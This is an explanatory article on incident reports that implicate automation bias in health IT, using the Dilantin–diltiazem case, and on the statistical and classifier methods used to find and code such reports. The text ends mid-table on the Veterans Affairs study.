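# Patient safety incident reports that implicate automation bias in health IT

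## What incident reports record, and what automation bias means

An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong in a patient's care, or could have. Hospitals, regulators and safety organizations collect these reports in databases and look for patterns. Some reports involve health IT, the software and hardware that store, move or interpret clinical information, including electronic health record, order entry and decision support systems. In some of those, a clinician acted on wrong computer output, or missed a problem because the computer gave no warning. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency behind such errors, which is to let a system's output, or the absence of a warning, replace one's own checking of the available information.

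### The Dilantin case

One Canadian case has become a common example. ISMP Canada based its 2016 medication safety bulletin, *Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology*, on a single report of the case from the national incident database. Its US sister organization, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), retold the case in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*.

An elderly patient entered hospital with new-onset seizures. The admission orders included the anticonvulsant phenytoin, 300 mg by mouth every evening, handwritten under its brand name, Dilantin. The pharmacy was about to close, so a staff member entered the order into the pharmacy computer to let nurses take the drug overnight from the ward's automated dispensing cabinet, which stores drugs under computer control and lists the patient's medications on a screen. Users chose a drug by typing its first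 three letters and picking from a drop-down list that mixed brand and generic names. The staff member typed "dil", was interrupted, and on returning selected diltiazem 300 mg. Diltiazem lowers blood pressure and slows the heart, and doctors do not use it for seizures.

Staff had correctly copied the Dilantin order by hand onto the patient's medication administration record, the daily sheet that nurses work from, and a nurse had checked the copy against the prescriber's order and cosigned it. The nurse who went to the cabinet for the evening dose saw that the sheet and the screen disagreed, and assumed the screen was correct. The patient received one dose of long-acting diltiazem. Staff found the error the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

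ISMP attributes two errors to automation bias. The pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem as the right drug in the order entry system, and the nurse trusted the cabinet's screen over the handwritten entry. The evidence of automation bias is much stronger for the nurse's error. The nurse had both drug names in view and followed the one on the screen, which is about as direct a sign of reliance as a written report can give. The pharmacy error looks more like a slip. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016), a consultancy's commentary on the bulletin, groups it with the cursor and pick-list errors that people have made since the first computers, and mentions that the staff member was fairly new to the area. The computer displayed a list without recommending diltiazem. If the staff member trusted anything too much, it was the finished entry on the screen, which apparently nobody compared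 again with the handwritten order.

### Commission, omission and complacency

ISMP defines automation bias as a tendency to favor information from technology and ignore a manual source that contradicts it, even when the manual source is right. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a broader definition from earlier psychological research, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful searching and thinking. The broader definition suits incident reports better because it also covers cases where the system displayed nothing.

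A commission error is acting on wrong output from a system. Both errors in the Dilantin case are commission errors on ISMP's reading. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt or warning, such as not questioning an excessive dose because no alert appeared.

A single event can contain both, and Patient Safety Solutions describes an insulin case that is close to a textbook example. A physician who did not usually order insulin misread "U-100", the strength of the formulation, as a dose of 100 units and entered that dose in the hospital's computerized order entry system (CPOE). The pharmacy system had no dose limits for insulin, so the order went through without a prompt for special review. The nurse thought the dose was rather high, but the barcodes on the wristband and syringe matched, the electronic record agreed, and the nurse gave the injection. Still uneasy,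 the nurse checked the patient's records, found a previous dose of 10 units, measured the blood glucose and gave intravenous dextrose before serious harm occurred. The barcode check had worked as designed, since the syringe did match the order, but it was not a check on whether the order made sense.

A related idea is automation complacency, in which a person monitors a system too little because they assume it is reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments on complacency and automation bias, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A nurse who stopped checking the paper sheet because the cabinet was always right would be complacent. The nurse in the Dilantin case did check the sheet, saw the conflict and followed the screen.

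Laboratory experiments can establish automation bias in a way that incident reports cannot. Lyell and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system, with one prescribing error in each scenario. In some scenarios the software gave correct alerts, in others it missed the error and flagged a safe drug instead, and in the control scenarios it gave no alerts. The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the built-in drug reference.

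| | No alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which students missed the genuine error | 49% | 78% |
| Scenarios in which students withheld the safe drug | 7% | 64% |

The control column matters most for reading incident reports, because students missed the genuine error about half the time without any software. A clinician who missed an overdose when the system gave no alert might well have missed it without the system too, and an incident report can't show what would have happened in that case. Lyell and colleagues also found that interruptions had no significant effect on automation bias, so the interruption in the Dilantin case may explain why the staff member picked the wrong line but not why anyone trusted the screen.

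### What a report contains and how it reaches a database

Most reporting forms combine structured fields with a free-text narrative. The World Health Organization's guidance, *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020), recommends a minimum set of fields covering the patient's age and sex, the time and place, the type of incident, suspected causes, the outcome, the action taken and the reporter's role. None of them records whether anyone relied on a computer. For the Dilantin case, fields like these might yield little more than "wrong drug" and "harm". Only the narrative can show that the nurse saw two drug names and chose the one on the screen.

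Narratives are also written early and give only a partial account. WHO notes that 1,000 reports in a database may come from 1,000 different people, each giving an opinion on the cause within minutes of the event.

The Dilantin report comes from Canada's National System for Incident Reporting (NSIR). When someone discovers an incident, they report it inside the facility, which reviews the details for data quality, finalizes the report and submits it anonymously to NSIR. The data then become available for analysis. According to the Canadian Institute for Health Information, which runs NSIR, users can also contact one another anonymously for more detail. This is useful because an outside analyst often cannot question the people who were there.

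In WHO's scheme, an incident report should lead to an assessment of the report, an investigation of causes, some insight into the wider system and a plan of action. Many reports never go through all these steps. WHO mentions one large hospital in the English Midlands that receives 30,000 reports a year.

### Who reports, and under what duty

Some reporting systems are voluntary and others are mandatory. *To Err Is Human* (2000), an early and influential US report on medical error from the National Academies, recommended that mandatory systems focus on errors that cause serious harm or death, so that the public could hold health care organizations accountable. It also recommended voluntary systems, with legal protection for the information reported to them. WHO warns that the purposes of the two kinds of system can conflict, because staff are less willing to file reports if they fear the consequences.

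The same database can hold both voluntary and mandatory reports. CIHI's *National System for Incident Reporting Privacy Impact Assessment* (2022) describes NSIR as voluntary, but Ontario has required its hospitals to report critical incidents involving medications and intravenous fluids to NSIR since October 2011, according to ISMP Canada's *Ontario Hospital Critical Incidents*. If NSIR contained unusually many serious medication events from Ontario, this requirement would be a more obvious explanation than any difference in Ontario's hospitals or their software.

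The reporter's job also shapes the content. The first account usually comes from front-line staff involved in the event, such as a nurse, pharmacist or physician, according to *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ notes elsewhere that nurses submit most hospital reports and doctors relatively few. This probably tilts the evidence on automation bias toward what nurses can see, such as the dispensing cabinet, the barcode scanner and the finished order. Reports are less likely to describe the moment a doctor accepted a bad suggestion on a prescribing screen.

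Risk managers, the hospital staff who deal with safety and liability, usually write their reports from other people's accounts. They may know how the internal inquiry ended but not what was on the screen during the incident.

Manufacturers are even further away. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and health care facilities must report certain device events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while clinicians and patients may report them voluntarily, according to FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*. Each party that reports an event creates its own record, so one event can appear up to four times in FDA's files, according to *MDR Data Files*. A manufacturer can examine the product, but much of what it submits has little detail. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) covers a BMJ study of manufacturers' summary reports,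 which bundle several events into one filing. In 57% of them the manufacturer identified no device or use problem, so an analyst can't use them to look for automation bias. Another 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

### Harm, near miss and hazard

Incident reports cover events that harmed a patient, as in the Dilantin case, as well as near misses and hazards. A near miss would have caused harm had someone not intervened. A hazard is a circumstance that could cause harm but has not yet done so in the reported case. The pharmacy's drop-down list, which brought up both Dilantin and diltiazem for the same three letters, was a hazard even before someone picked the wrong drug, and anyone who noticed it could have reported it.

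Definitions of a near miss vary, so counts depend on which one is used. WHO includes only incidents that did not reach the patient. In its example, staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line, but someone notices the mistake before the transfusion starts. If the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, WHO classes the event as a no-harm incident. The Common Formats, AHRQ's standard definitions for US reporting, also exclude incidents that reached the patient from near misses, and they use "unsafe condition" for what others call a hazard (Florida Hospital Association, *Common Formats*). Patient Safety Solutions calls the insulin case a near miss because the nurse's second look prevented serious injury. The case does not meet WHO's definition, because the patient had already received 100 units.

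Near-miss reports are particularly useful for studying automation bias because they often describe someone who did check the output, which gives some idea of what made the error noticeable.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Incident reports can show which kinds of failure occur, but not how often. AHRQ's primer attributes this to a missing denominator, since reports supply the number of events of some type but not the number of patients exposed to the risk. The count of events is also incomplete, because people choose what to report. WHO cites studies in which reporting systems detected 7–15% of adverse events.

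Put as a formula, the expected number of reports is

reports = N × p × r

where N is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, p is the probability of failure on each, and r is the probability that someone reports it. An analyst knows only the left-hand side. Suppose a database holds 30 reports of nurses who followed a wrong cabinet display. That could mean 300 such events with one in ten reported, or 60 with half reported, and in either case the number of wrong displays might have been a thousand or a hundred thousand. For automation bias N is especially hard to find, because it counts only the occasions when the system was wrong, or silent when it should have warned, and the clinician had some means of noticing. People who file reports do not count those.

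A rise in reports is ambiguous for the same reason. AHRQ observes that some institutions celebrate an increase as a sign of a healthy reporting culture, while others celebrate a decrease as a sign of fewer events.

Although the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* says they cannot be used to estimate event rates, follow changes in rates over time or compare devices. It also says that a report alone does not establish that the device caused the event.

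Incident reports also omit the cases in which computer advice helped. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) summarizes a simulation by Kate Goddard and colleagues, in which clinicians prescribed for 20 hypothetical cases, saw computer advice that might be right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The advice improved the decision in 13.1% of cases and turned a correct decision into an incorrect one in 5.2%. Only the 5.2% could generate incident reports, because nobody files one when the computer was right. A system that helps more often than it harms can therefore still produce many reports of harmful reliance.

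### The order of the work

An analyst first finds the reports that involve health IT. This can be hard, since the Dilantin report could easily be filed under "wrong drug" with no mention of software outside the narrative. The analyst then classifies the failure as either a technical problem in the hardware, software or network or a use problem on the part of the person, though a drop-down list that makes the wrong choice easy fits neither category well. Next, the analyst judges whether reliance played a part. The analyst also has to allow for blame, because a reporter may fault the nurse and leave out the list, and for similar events that nobody reported. The final step, action, depends on the earlier answers. If the list was at fault, a hospital might adopt the suggestion of ISMP's Matthew Grissinger that users type four letters, enough to separate "dila" from "dilt".

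## Finding health IT reports in a large database

Few reporting forms identify software reliably, and reporters' own labels help little, so an analyst has to find health IT reports by their wording. *Exploration and Initial Development of Text Classification Models* (2019) drew on 1.735 million reports from Pennsylvania's state system and a large Mid-Atlantic health system. Reporters had marked only 2,635 (0.15%) as related to health IT.

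Analysts can search by keyword, train a text classifier on reports that people have labelled, or have a large language model read each narrative. Precision and recall measure how well these methods work. Precision is the share of retrieved reports that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant reports that are retrieved. Analysts can measure precision by reading only the retrieved reports, but recall takes far more work because they must also read some of the reports that the method did not retrieve. Many studies combine the two in an F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only if both are high.

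### Keyword search

A keyword search returns every report that contains a word from a list. It is quick and exactly repeatable, but its results depend on which words are listed. In 2012 Sparnon and Marella, of the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, searched the state's reporting system (PA-PSRS) for twelve terms plus the names of electronic health record (EHR) suppliers and products. The terms included abbreviations such as "emr" and "ehr", and words that staff might use to describe a screen, such as "dropdown", "default", "mouse" and "link".

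The search returned many reports that had nothing to do with the software. In some, a patient had fallen and staff had only documented the fall in the EHR. Others concerned paper charts, or errors made by hand outside the EHR, such as pulling the wrong drug from a cabinet. A short account of the Dilantin case that mentioned only the cabinet could easily have ended up in that last group.

The search also missed relevant reports. Its list had no terms for missing, lost or corrupted data, although some of those reports turned up anyway. Product names date quickly and vary between hospitals, and *The need for a refined classification system and national incident reporting system* mentions that there may be too many digital systems to search for by name. No search could find some events. Many Pennsylvania facilities may classify a computer or network failure as an "infrastructure failure", and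 only the state's Department of Health can see those reports.

### The Pennsylvania retrieval

The keyword search returned 8,003 reports from June 2004 to May 2012. To avoid reading them all, the analysts combined hand review with a classifier.

The team first selected about 20% of the reports at random, 1,567 in all. One analyst read these and judged 933 of them (59.5%) relevant to EHR safety. The team then used the 1,567 labelled reports to train and validate a Naive Bayes model, and applied it to the 6,436 reports that nobody had read. The model flagged 2,500 of these as relevant. Analysts read the flagged reports and confirmed 2,166, a precision of 87%. Together with the 933 from the random sample, these made up the 3,099 reports in the published analysis. Nobody checked the 3,936 reports that the model rejected.

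A Naive Bayes model starts from the share of relevant reports in the training set and adjusts it for each word in a new report:

odds(relevant, given the words) = odds(relevant) × product over all words of [P(word | relevant) / P(word | irrelevant)]

A word that is four times as common in relevant reports as in irrelevant ones multiplies the odds that a report is relevant by four. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent. "Drop-down" and "menu" usually occur together, but the model counts them as separate evidence, which tends to push its probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

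Sparnon and Marella did not estimate how many relevant reports the model missed, but their random sample allows an estimate. If 59.5% of the sample was relevant, about 59.5% of the other 6,436 reports should have been too, or roughly 3,830. The model found 2,166 of them, a recall of about 57%. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 54% to 59%. About 1,670 of the reports the model rejected, or 42%, would then be relevant. This assumes that the analysts who screened the 2,500 flagged reports were about as strict as the one who read the sample.

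That is a poor result for a model with a reported area under the curve of 0.927. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen relevant report higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A model can rank reports well and still have low recall if the cut-off is too strict. More importantly, Sparnon and Marella calculated the area under the curve after dropping every prediction with less than 90% confidence, so it excludes the difficult reports.

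The missed reports were also not a random selection. The same scaling works for particular kinds of event.

| Kind of report | Relevant in the random sample | Expected in the other 6,436 | Found by the model | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant reports | 933 | 3,830 | 2,166 | 57% |
| Medication errors | 552 | 2,270 | 1,964 | 87% |
| Errors in procedures, treatments or tests | 292 | 1,200 | 123 | 10% |
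| Tagged "not alerted" | 17 | 70 | 10 | 14% |

The model was good at finding medication errors but almost useless for errors in laboratory tests and procedures, probably because medication reports dominated the training set and share a lot of vocabulary. The published share of medication errors among the EHR reports, 81%, is therefore inflated. The share was 59% in the random sample, the only part of the data that the model did not influence. The counts in the "not alerted" row are small, but this row matters most for automation bias because its reports are the closest to omission errors.

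Reading a random sample of 200 of the 3,936 rejected reports would have exposed the problem, because it would have shown the share of relevant ones to within about seven percentage points. Analysts who use a classifier should routinely check rejected reports this way, and readers should be suspicious of any retrieval that omits the check.

### Why rare reports produce false alarms

The keyword search made classification much easier because more than half of its 8,003 hits were relevant, whereas only a tiny proportion of reports are relevant in a whole database.

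Suppose that 0.23% of reports concern computers, and that a classifier has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90% and a specificity of 95%. This means that it flags 90% of the reports that concern computers and correctly rejects 95% of the rest. Out of 100,000 reports, 230 concern computers, and the classifier flags 207 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,770, which is about 4,990 false alarms. Only about 4% of the roughly 5,200 flagged reports are therefore relevant.

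In general, with π as the share of relevant reports,

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Specificity would have to be about 99.8% for half the alarms in this example to be right. The original classifier would be right about 96% of the time on the Pennsylvania keyword hits, where π was 59.5%. This is a good reason to run a broad keyword search first, though the classifier then can't recover reports the keywords missed.

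Researchers often train and test classifiers on balanced sets, half relevant reports and half irrelevant, because a classifier learns little when nearly every example is irrelevant. Precision measured on an artificial mix like this is close to meaningless for a real database, where relevant reports are rare.

### Classifiers trained on MAUDE

In *Using statistical text classification to identify health information technology incidents*, Chai, Anthony and colleagues (2013) used 570,272 reports sent to MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, between January 2008 and July 2010. Of these, 1,534 concerned health IT. They classified the reports with regularized logistic regression, which gives each word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights, with a penalty that stops the model from relying too heavily on rare words. Some of their datasets had equal numbers of health IT and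 other reports, while others kept the natural proportion of about 0.3% health IT reports.

F1 was 0.995 on the balanced data and 0.954 on the natural mix. But training on balanced data raised recall to 0.989 and cut precision to 0.165, or about five false alarms for every true report. At the natural proportion, those figures imply a specificity of roughly 98.5%. The balanced F1 gave no indication of this low precision.

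Later results are also less impressive once the rarity of health IT reports is taken into account. Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a neural network that represents each word in its context and was already trained on clinical notes. They trained and tested it on 3,705 MAUDE reports, half of them about health IT. On 741 test reports it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 98.9%, with four false alarms among about 370 irrelevant reports. At that rate, it would have raised about 5,500 false alarms on the 513,183 reports from the period that experts had labelled as unrelated to health IT. With only 1,857 true reports to find, its precision would have been about 25%. Four errors are too few for a firm estimate, but the true figure is very unlikely to be near 98.9%. *Creating a database for health IT events* (2020), which aimed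 to build a public collection of such reports from MAUDE, also used a near-balanced set, with 3,521 health IT reports and 3,473 others.

Luschi and colleagues examined their model's four false alarms and found that the experts had mislabeled two of them. One report described a mix-up of images after a communication failure and the other a system that froze during an examination, so both arguably concerned health IT. In a third, the model had put too much weight on the word "handpiece", which it had learned to associate with health IT. The words that weighed most toward a health IT classification included "software" and "screen", but also "centricity" and "itrak", which look like product names. A classifier that depends on product names shares some weaknesses with a keyword list.

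Training labels matter at least as much as the choice of model. In *Automated Classification of Clinical Incident Types*, Gupta, Koprinska and Patrick sorted Australian hospital reports into 12 types and compared training labels from ordinary clinicians with labels from someone who had used the reporting system for over ten years. The expert's labels raised the best classifier's accuracy from 79.6% to 81.3% and the worst classifier's from 41% to 55%. A thirteenth type, "primary care", had only 31 reports and a vague definition, and no classifier found more than about 10% of them. Health IT incidents are also rare and hard to define, and *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* argues that fixed categories capture them poorly.

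In a 2023 conference paper, *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Wang, Lyell and colleagues tried to find reports on devices that use machine learning. A manual search of MAUDE had found 275 of them, about 0.005% of the total. The researchers mixed these with 5.4 million other reports, keeping the natural proportion, and trained four support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two groups of labelled examples. One used only the narrative, one used the narrative and the device's brand name, one used the narrative and the device's generic type, and one used all three.

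The fourth classifier performed best on the held-out test data, with an F1 of 97%. But it flagged 7,707 of the 895,627 new reports from the following five months, and the researchers judged it unreliable, perhaps because it had overfitted to the few training examples. The other three classifiers together flagged 52 reports, of which 40 were genuine. All 29 reports that all three flagged were genuine, so agreement between classifiers was a useful sign. Only the narrative classifier found devices that were not in the training data.

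Recall is less certain. The paper gives 72% for the narrative classifier on the test data, but it also lists 68 machine learning reports in the test set and 27 misses, which would make recall 60%. Nobody measured recall on the new reports, since that would have meant reading a large share of nearly 900,000 narratives. Wang and colleagues note that the share of genuine reports they found, 0.0045%, was close to the earlier 0.005%, but this is weak evidence of good recall because the use of such devices was growing.

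Researchers have tried many other methods, but mostly under test conditions. *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology* (Surian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 45 studies, some of which used system data rather than incident reports, and concluded that much was still unknown about how well the methods work in real settings. The results of the 2019 usability study are perhaps closer to what an analyst should expect from hospital reports. Five experts labelled 5,911 narratives, and the best model reached an F1 of only 66% at identifying those in which poor usability had probably contributed. Hospital staff write less uniformly than device manufacturers, and coding usability requires judgment. The three experts who coded it fully agreed in 75% of cases.

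### Language models

A large language model can classify reports without a training set of labelled examples. The analyst writes instructions, and the model assigns each narrative a category, usually with a reason. It can classify "the wrong one was highlighted when I hit enter" as being about a computer even without an obvious keyword. Its performance depends heavily on the instructions.

In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to decide whether incident reports from Sweden's Västmanland region described medication errors. They first gave the model examples of earlier classifications, but it agreed with the human labels only about 50% of the time, because the more than 500 people who had classified the reports were inconsistent. Agreement rose to 67% when the model relied on its own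 knowledge, and to 75% when it was given explicit rules. The researchers then added rules of thumb used by experienced hospital pharmacists and a second prompt for critiquing each answer. Pharmacists reviewed the disputed cases, and the team revised the instructions accordingly.

In the final test, the model's classifications matched those of two pharmacists on 192 of 200 reports (96.0%; 95% confidence interval 92.3–98.3%). In five of the eight disagreements, the model classified the report as a medication error and the pharmacists did not. It once misidentified the name of a sales catalogue as a drug. Agreement was lower, at 76.5%, for subcategories such as prescription, dispensing and transcription.

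The system also ran the classification and the critique three times each, and the agreement among the six answers gives a rough measure of how reliable the result is for each report. Krifors and colleagues suggest accepting a 6–0 or 5–1 result and sending a 4–2 or 3–3 split to a person. This is sensible for ambiguous reports, but all six answers can still be wrong if the instructions are wrong.

An analyst cannot infer from the 96.0% how the model would perform on a whole database. Krifors and colleagues describe the 200 reports as medication error reports, but such errors make up only 5–6% of the roughly 13,000 incidents that the region records each year. If nearly all the test reports concerned medication, the test gives little evidence of how often the model would raise false alarms on the other 94–95%. False alarms would be the main worry in a search for health IT incidents, which are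 much rarer.

Newer models are better at interpreting the facts in a report than at identifying missing ones. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 5,074 generated narratives. The models had to determine whether Minnesota's rules required a hospital to report each event. The researchers left a decisive fact out of some narratives, and the model could request it from a simulated record system. Other narratives included all the facts, but the rules were ambiguous and the correct answer was "uncertain".

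| Model | Correct verdicts | Noticing missing facts (F1) | Recognizing ambiguity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 88.2 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3% | 83.4 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 77.7 | 12.8 |

GPT-5 was right about nine times in ten overall but hardly ever labeled a case uncertain. A retrieval system that did the same would sort vague health IT reports into "yes" or "no" without marking which answers were guesses. Smaller models did much worse in all these respects.

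Language models can also add information that is not in the narrative. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, asked four models for the root causes of 19 published incidents. Depending on the model, 11% to 61% of the outputs contained fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate information. Finding causes is a more open-ended task than answering yes or no, and the four models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current. Still, an analyst who asks a model whether software contributed to an incident should also ask it to quote the supporting text, and check that the quote appears in the report.

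None of these studies set out to find health IT reports. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) trained a smaller language model to detect high-severity reports in radiation oncology and tested it on reports from another source. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used GPT-4.1 to recode 1,841 MAUDE reports on devices with AI, which the researchers had retrieved through the FDA's list of authorized AI devices rather than with the model. Four human judges compared the model's codes with the manufacturers' on a sample of reports where the two differed. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's codes in 88% of cases for the type of event and 74% for the device problem. None of these studies used a model to find cases where a clinician had relied on a computer's output,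 so the accuracy of language models at that task is unknown.

### Reports that never mention the system

Suppose someone had filed the Dilantin case as "Patient given diltiazem 300 mg instead of Dilantin 300 mg. Low blood pressure, recovered." The report would contain no terms for a keyword search to match and no words that a classifier has learned to connect with software. A language model might guess that someone picked the wrong line from a list, since the drug names begin with the same letters, but the names also look alike in bad handwriting. Even a better model couldn't determine which happened, because the report doesn't include that information.

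Sparnon and Marella acknowledged that their search could miss reports whose writers did not recognize the role of health IT. A nurse or pharmacist who does not suspect that a screen's layout led to the wrong choice may report only having chosen the wrong drug. Published recall figures do not count such reports as misses, because the experts who label the test data rely on the same narratives as the software. A recall of 98.9% therefore means that the classifier found 98.9% of the reports that a person could recognize as involving health IT.

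Even reports that mention the system are hard to count if a search misses them. If one rejected report in a thousand concerned health IT, a random sample of 1,000 rejected reports would contain one relevant report on average and often none. In a database of 1.7 million reports, the search would have missed about 1,700 relevant ones.

The remedies all use information from outside the narrative. Li and colleagues' device list works even when the narrative doesn't mention software, but it covers only products that the FDA has authorized as devices, and Sparnon and Marella noted in 2012 that EHR, order entry and pharmacy systems were not among them. Inside a hospital, an analyst can compare a suspicious report with the order and dispensing records. Sparnon and Marella proposed adding EHR event types to the reporting form so that staff would have to consider whether the EHR was involved. In the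 2019 study, staff marked only 0.15% of reports as health IT, which suggests that such an option is not enough by itself. Some of the 12 safety analysts interviewed for that study wanted a classifier to suggest categories while the reporter is still filling in the form. The classifier could also prompt the reporter, who knows what happened, to say whether a screen, an alert or a default was involved.

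## Classifying what went wrong

After analysts find the health IT reports, they code each one by the kind of failure it describes. The codes let them count failures and compare hospitals, but the choice of coding scheme also affects the findings, because the same event can count as a doctor's mistake under one scheme and a software fault under another.

### The Magrabi classification

The Australian researcher Farah Magrabi and colleagues used incident reports to develop a classification scheme for health IT. In *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents* (2010), they began with the 0.2% of reports in an Australian collection that were computer-related. The early scheme had 32 categories. Magrabi, Ong and colleagues then applied it to 436 events from MAUDE in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification* (2012). They reviewed some of the events repeatedly to find problems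 that fitted no category, and added four software categories, for a total of 36.

The categories cover problems with information as it enters a system, moves between systems and reaches the user. Two further groups cover general technical problems and contributing factors. The table below uses the list that Sparnon and Marella applied to the Pennsylvania reports. Asterisks mark the four categories from 2012.

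| Group | Technical problems | Use problems |
|---|---|---|
| Information input | Data capture down or unavailable | Wrong input; missing data; failure to update data; failure to communicate or carry out a task |
| Information transfer | Network down or slow; problem at the interface between systems | None |
| Information output | Output device down or unavailable; record unavailable; output or display error | Wrong record retrieved; missing data (did not look at the complete record); did not look; not alerted |
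| General technical | Computer system down or too slow; software not available; unable to log in; data loss; software functionality\*; system configuration\*; device interface\*; network configuration\* | None |
| Contributing factors | None | Staffing or training; interruption; multitasking; failure to log off |

The table has 26 entries, so the total of 36 seems to include headings such as "software issue".

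A report can receive several codes. In one Pennsylvania event, a pharmacist entered the correct start date for Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, but the interface with the administration system moved it to the next day. The nurse signed off the order without confirming the entry, and the patient missed a dose. Sparnon and Marella coded this as an interface problem, a display error, a problem with a default setting and a failure to look at the complete record.

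A report can receive more than one code, so a category's share of codes differs from its share of reports. Sparnon and Marella assigned 3,946 codes to 3,099 reports. Wrong input made up 47% of the codes but appeared in about 60% of the reports.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *A health IT-related classification system* (2019) contains a later version of the scheme, with 24 categories in four groups: availability and infrastructure, using the system, problems with the system, and transitions such as software updates or a move from paper. By then, researchers had tested the scheme on 850 incidents from the English health service and 90 from Australian general practice. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2019 as the basis for a technical specification, ISO/TS 20405. Two studies that cite "the Magrabi classification" may therefore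 have used different lists of categories.

### The split into technical and use problems

According to *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*, coders usually decide first whether a problem is technical or a use problem, and then choose a detailed category. The first decision most affects what happens next, because a technical problem usually goes to the supplier or the IT department, while a use problem often leads to more training.

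Technical problems can be hard to distinguish from use problems. Sparnon and Marella found many reports about default values and created a new code for them. After corresponding with Magrabi, they classified the problem as technical if the system had replaced a user's entry with a default (221 reports), and as a failure to update data, which is a use problem, if the user had left a wrong prefilled value unchanged (70 reports). But someone had chosen those prefilled values, and a better choice might have prevented some of those 70 errors.

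*Classifying Health Information Technology patient safety related incidents* (Warm and Edwards, 2012) independently tested the scheme on 149 incidents from Wales. They classified 77% as technical and 10% as use problems, and could not classify the other 13%. Most of these concerned broken telephones, but four were computer hardware failures, for which the scheme had no category. The later Australian version has categories for faulty workstations and printers.

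Warm and Edwards also found output errors that the scheme misclassified as human errors. Dental software had repeatedly displayed other patients' X-rays, but the scheme listed "wrong record retrieved" only as a human error. Their own use category has a similar weakness. In 10 of its 15 incidents, the system was running but would not let the user record or open a patient's details, which sounds more like a technical fault or a permissions problem. Reclassifying those 10 would reduce the category's share of incidents from 10% to about 3%. The share of technical incidents is also high partly because the search drew on a category called "IT/telecommunications failure/overload".

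### Agreement between coders

If two people code the same reports independently, their agreement gives some idea of how clear the categories are. Raw agreement can be misleading, because coders who use one category most of the time will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the MAUDE study by Magrabi and colleagues, 96% of problems were technical and 4% were use problems. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.96² + 0.04² = 92% of the time. An observed agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of 0.35, compared with 0.90 if technical and use problems were evenly split.

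Wyatt, Benning and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a Taxonomy for Medication-Related Patient Safety Events*, published both raw agreement and kappa for a scheme they developed at the Mayo Clinic. Agreement was 87.8% on event reports (kappa 0.688) and 73.6% on help desk tickets (kappa 0.556). The gap is 14 percentage points in raw agreement but slightly smaller in kappa, at 0.13, because the formula implies chance agreement of about 61% for the reports and 41% for the tickets.

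Excluding reports can also raise agreement between coders. In *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021) reported 97.7% agreement on 427 Finnish incidents after seven rounds of coding and discussion. They had rejected 74 of the original 501 reports, mostly for lack of detail. If all 74 counted as disagreements, agreement would be 83%. That is a harsh way to count, but someone coding all of a hospital's reports would have to deal with such reports too.

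High agreement between coders also doesn't make a code correct. In the Swedish study, kappa was 0.89 for the type of incident, 0.85 for contributing factors and 0.87 for consequences, but the two coders worked from the results of manufacturers' investigations. If a manufacturer had wrongly blamed the user, both coders could easily have repeated the mistake.

Coders with the same training may share assumptions as well. *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors* compared how medical and IT experts explained the same events. In one event, a nurse left a default quantity unchanged and dispensed 30 doses of amoxicillin instead of 21. Both groups listed clinical staff as a cause, but the medical experts also listed the application's implementation and maintenance, while the IT experts listed its development. Pairing a medical coder with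 an IT coder would probably lower kappa but produce a better list of causes.

### The sociotechnical model and the Veterans Affairs study

Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh's model treats technology, its users and the organization around them as one "sociotechnical" system with eight dimensions. In *An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns*, Meeks, Smith and colleagues (2014) applied the model to 100 investigations from the US Department of Veterans Affairs' large national health system.

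| Dimension | What it covers | Investigations (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | The computing infrastructure behind clinical applications and devices | 76 |
| Clinical content | Text, numbers and images in the applications | 38 |
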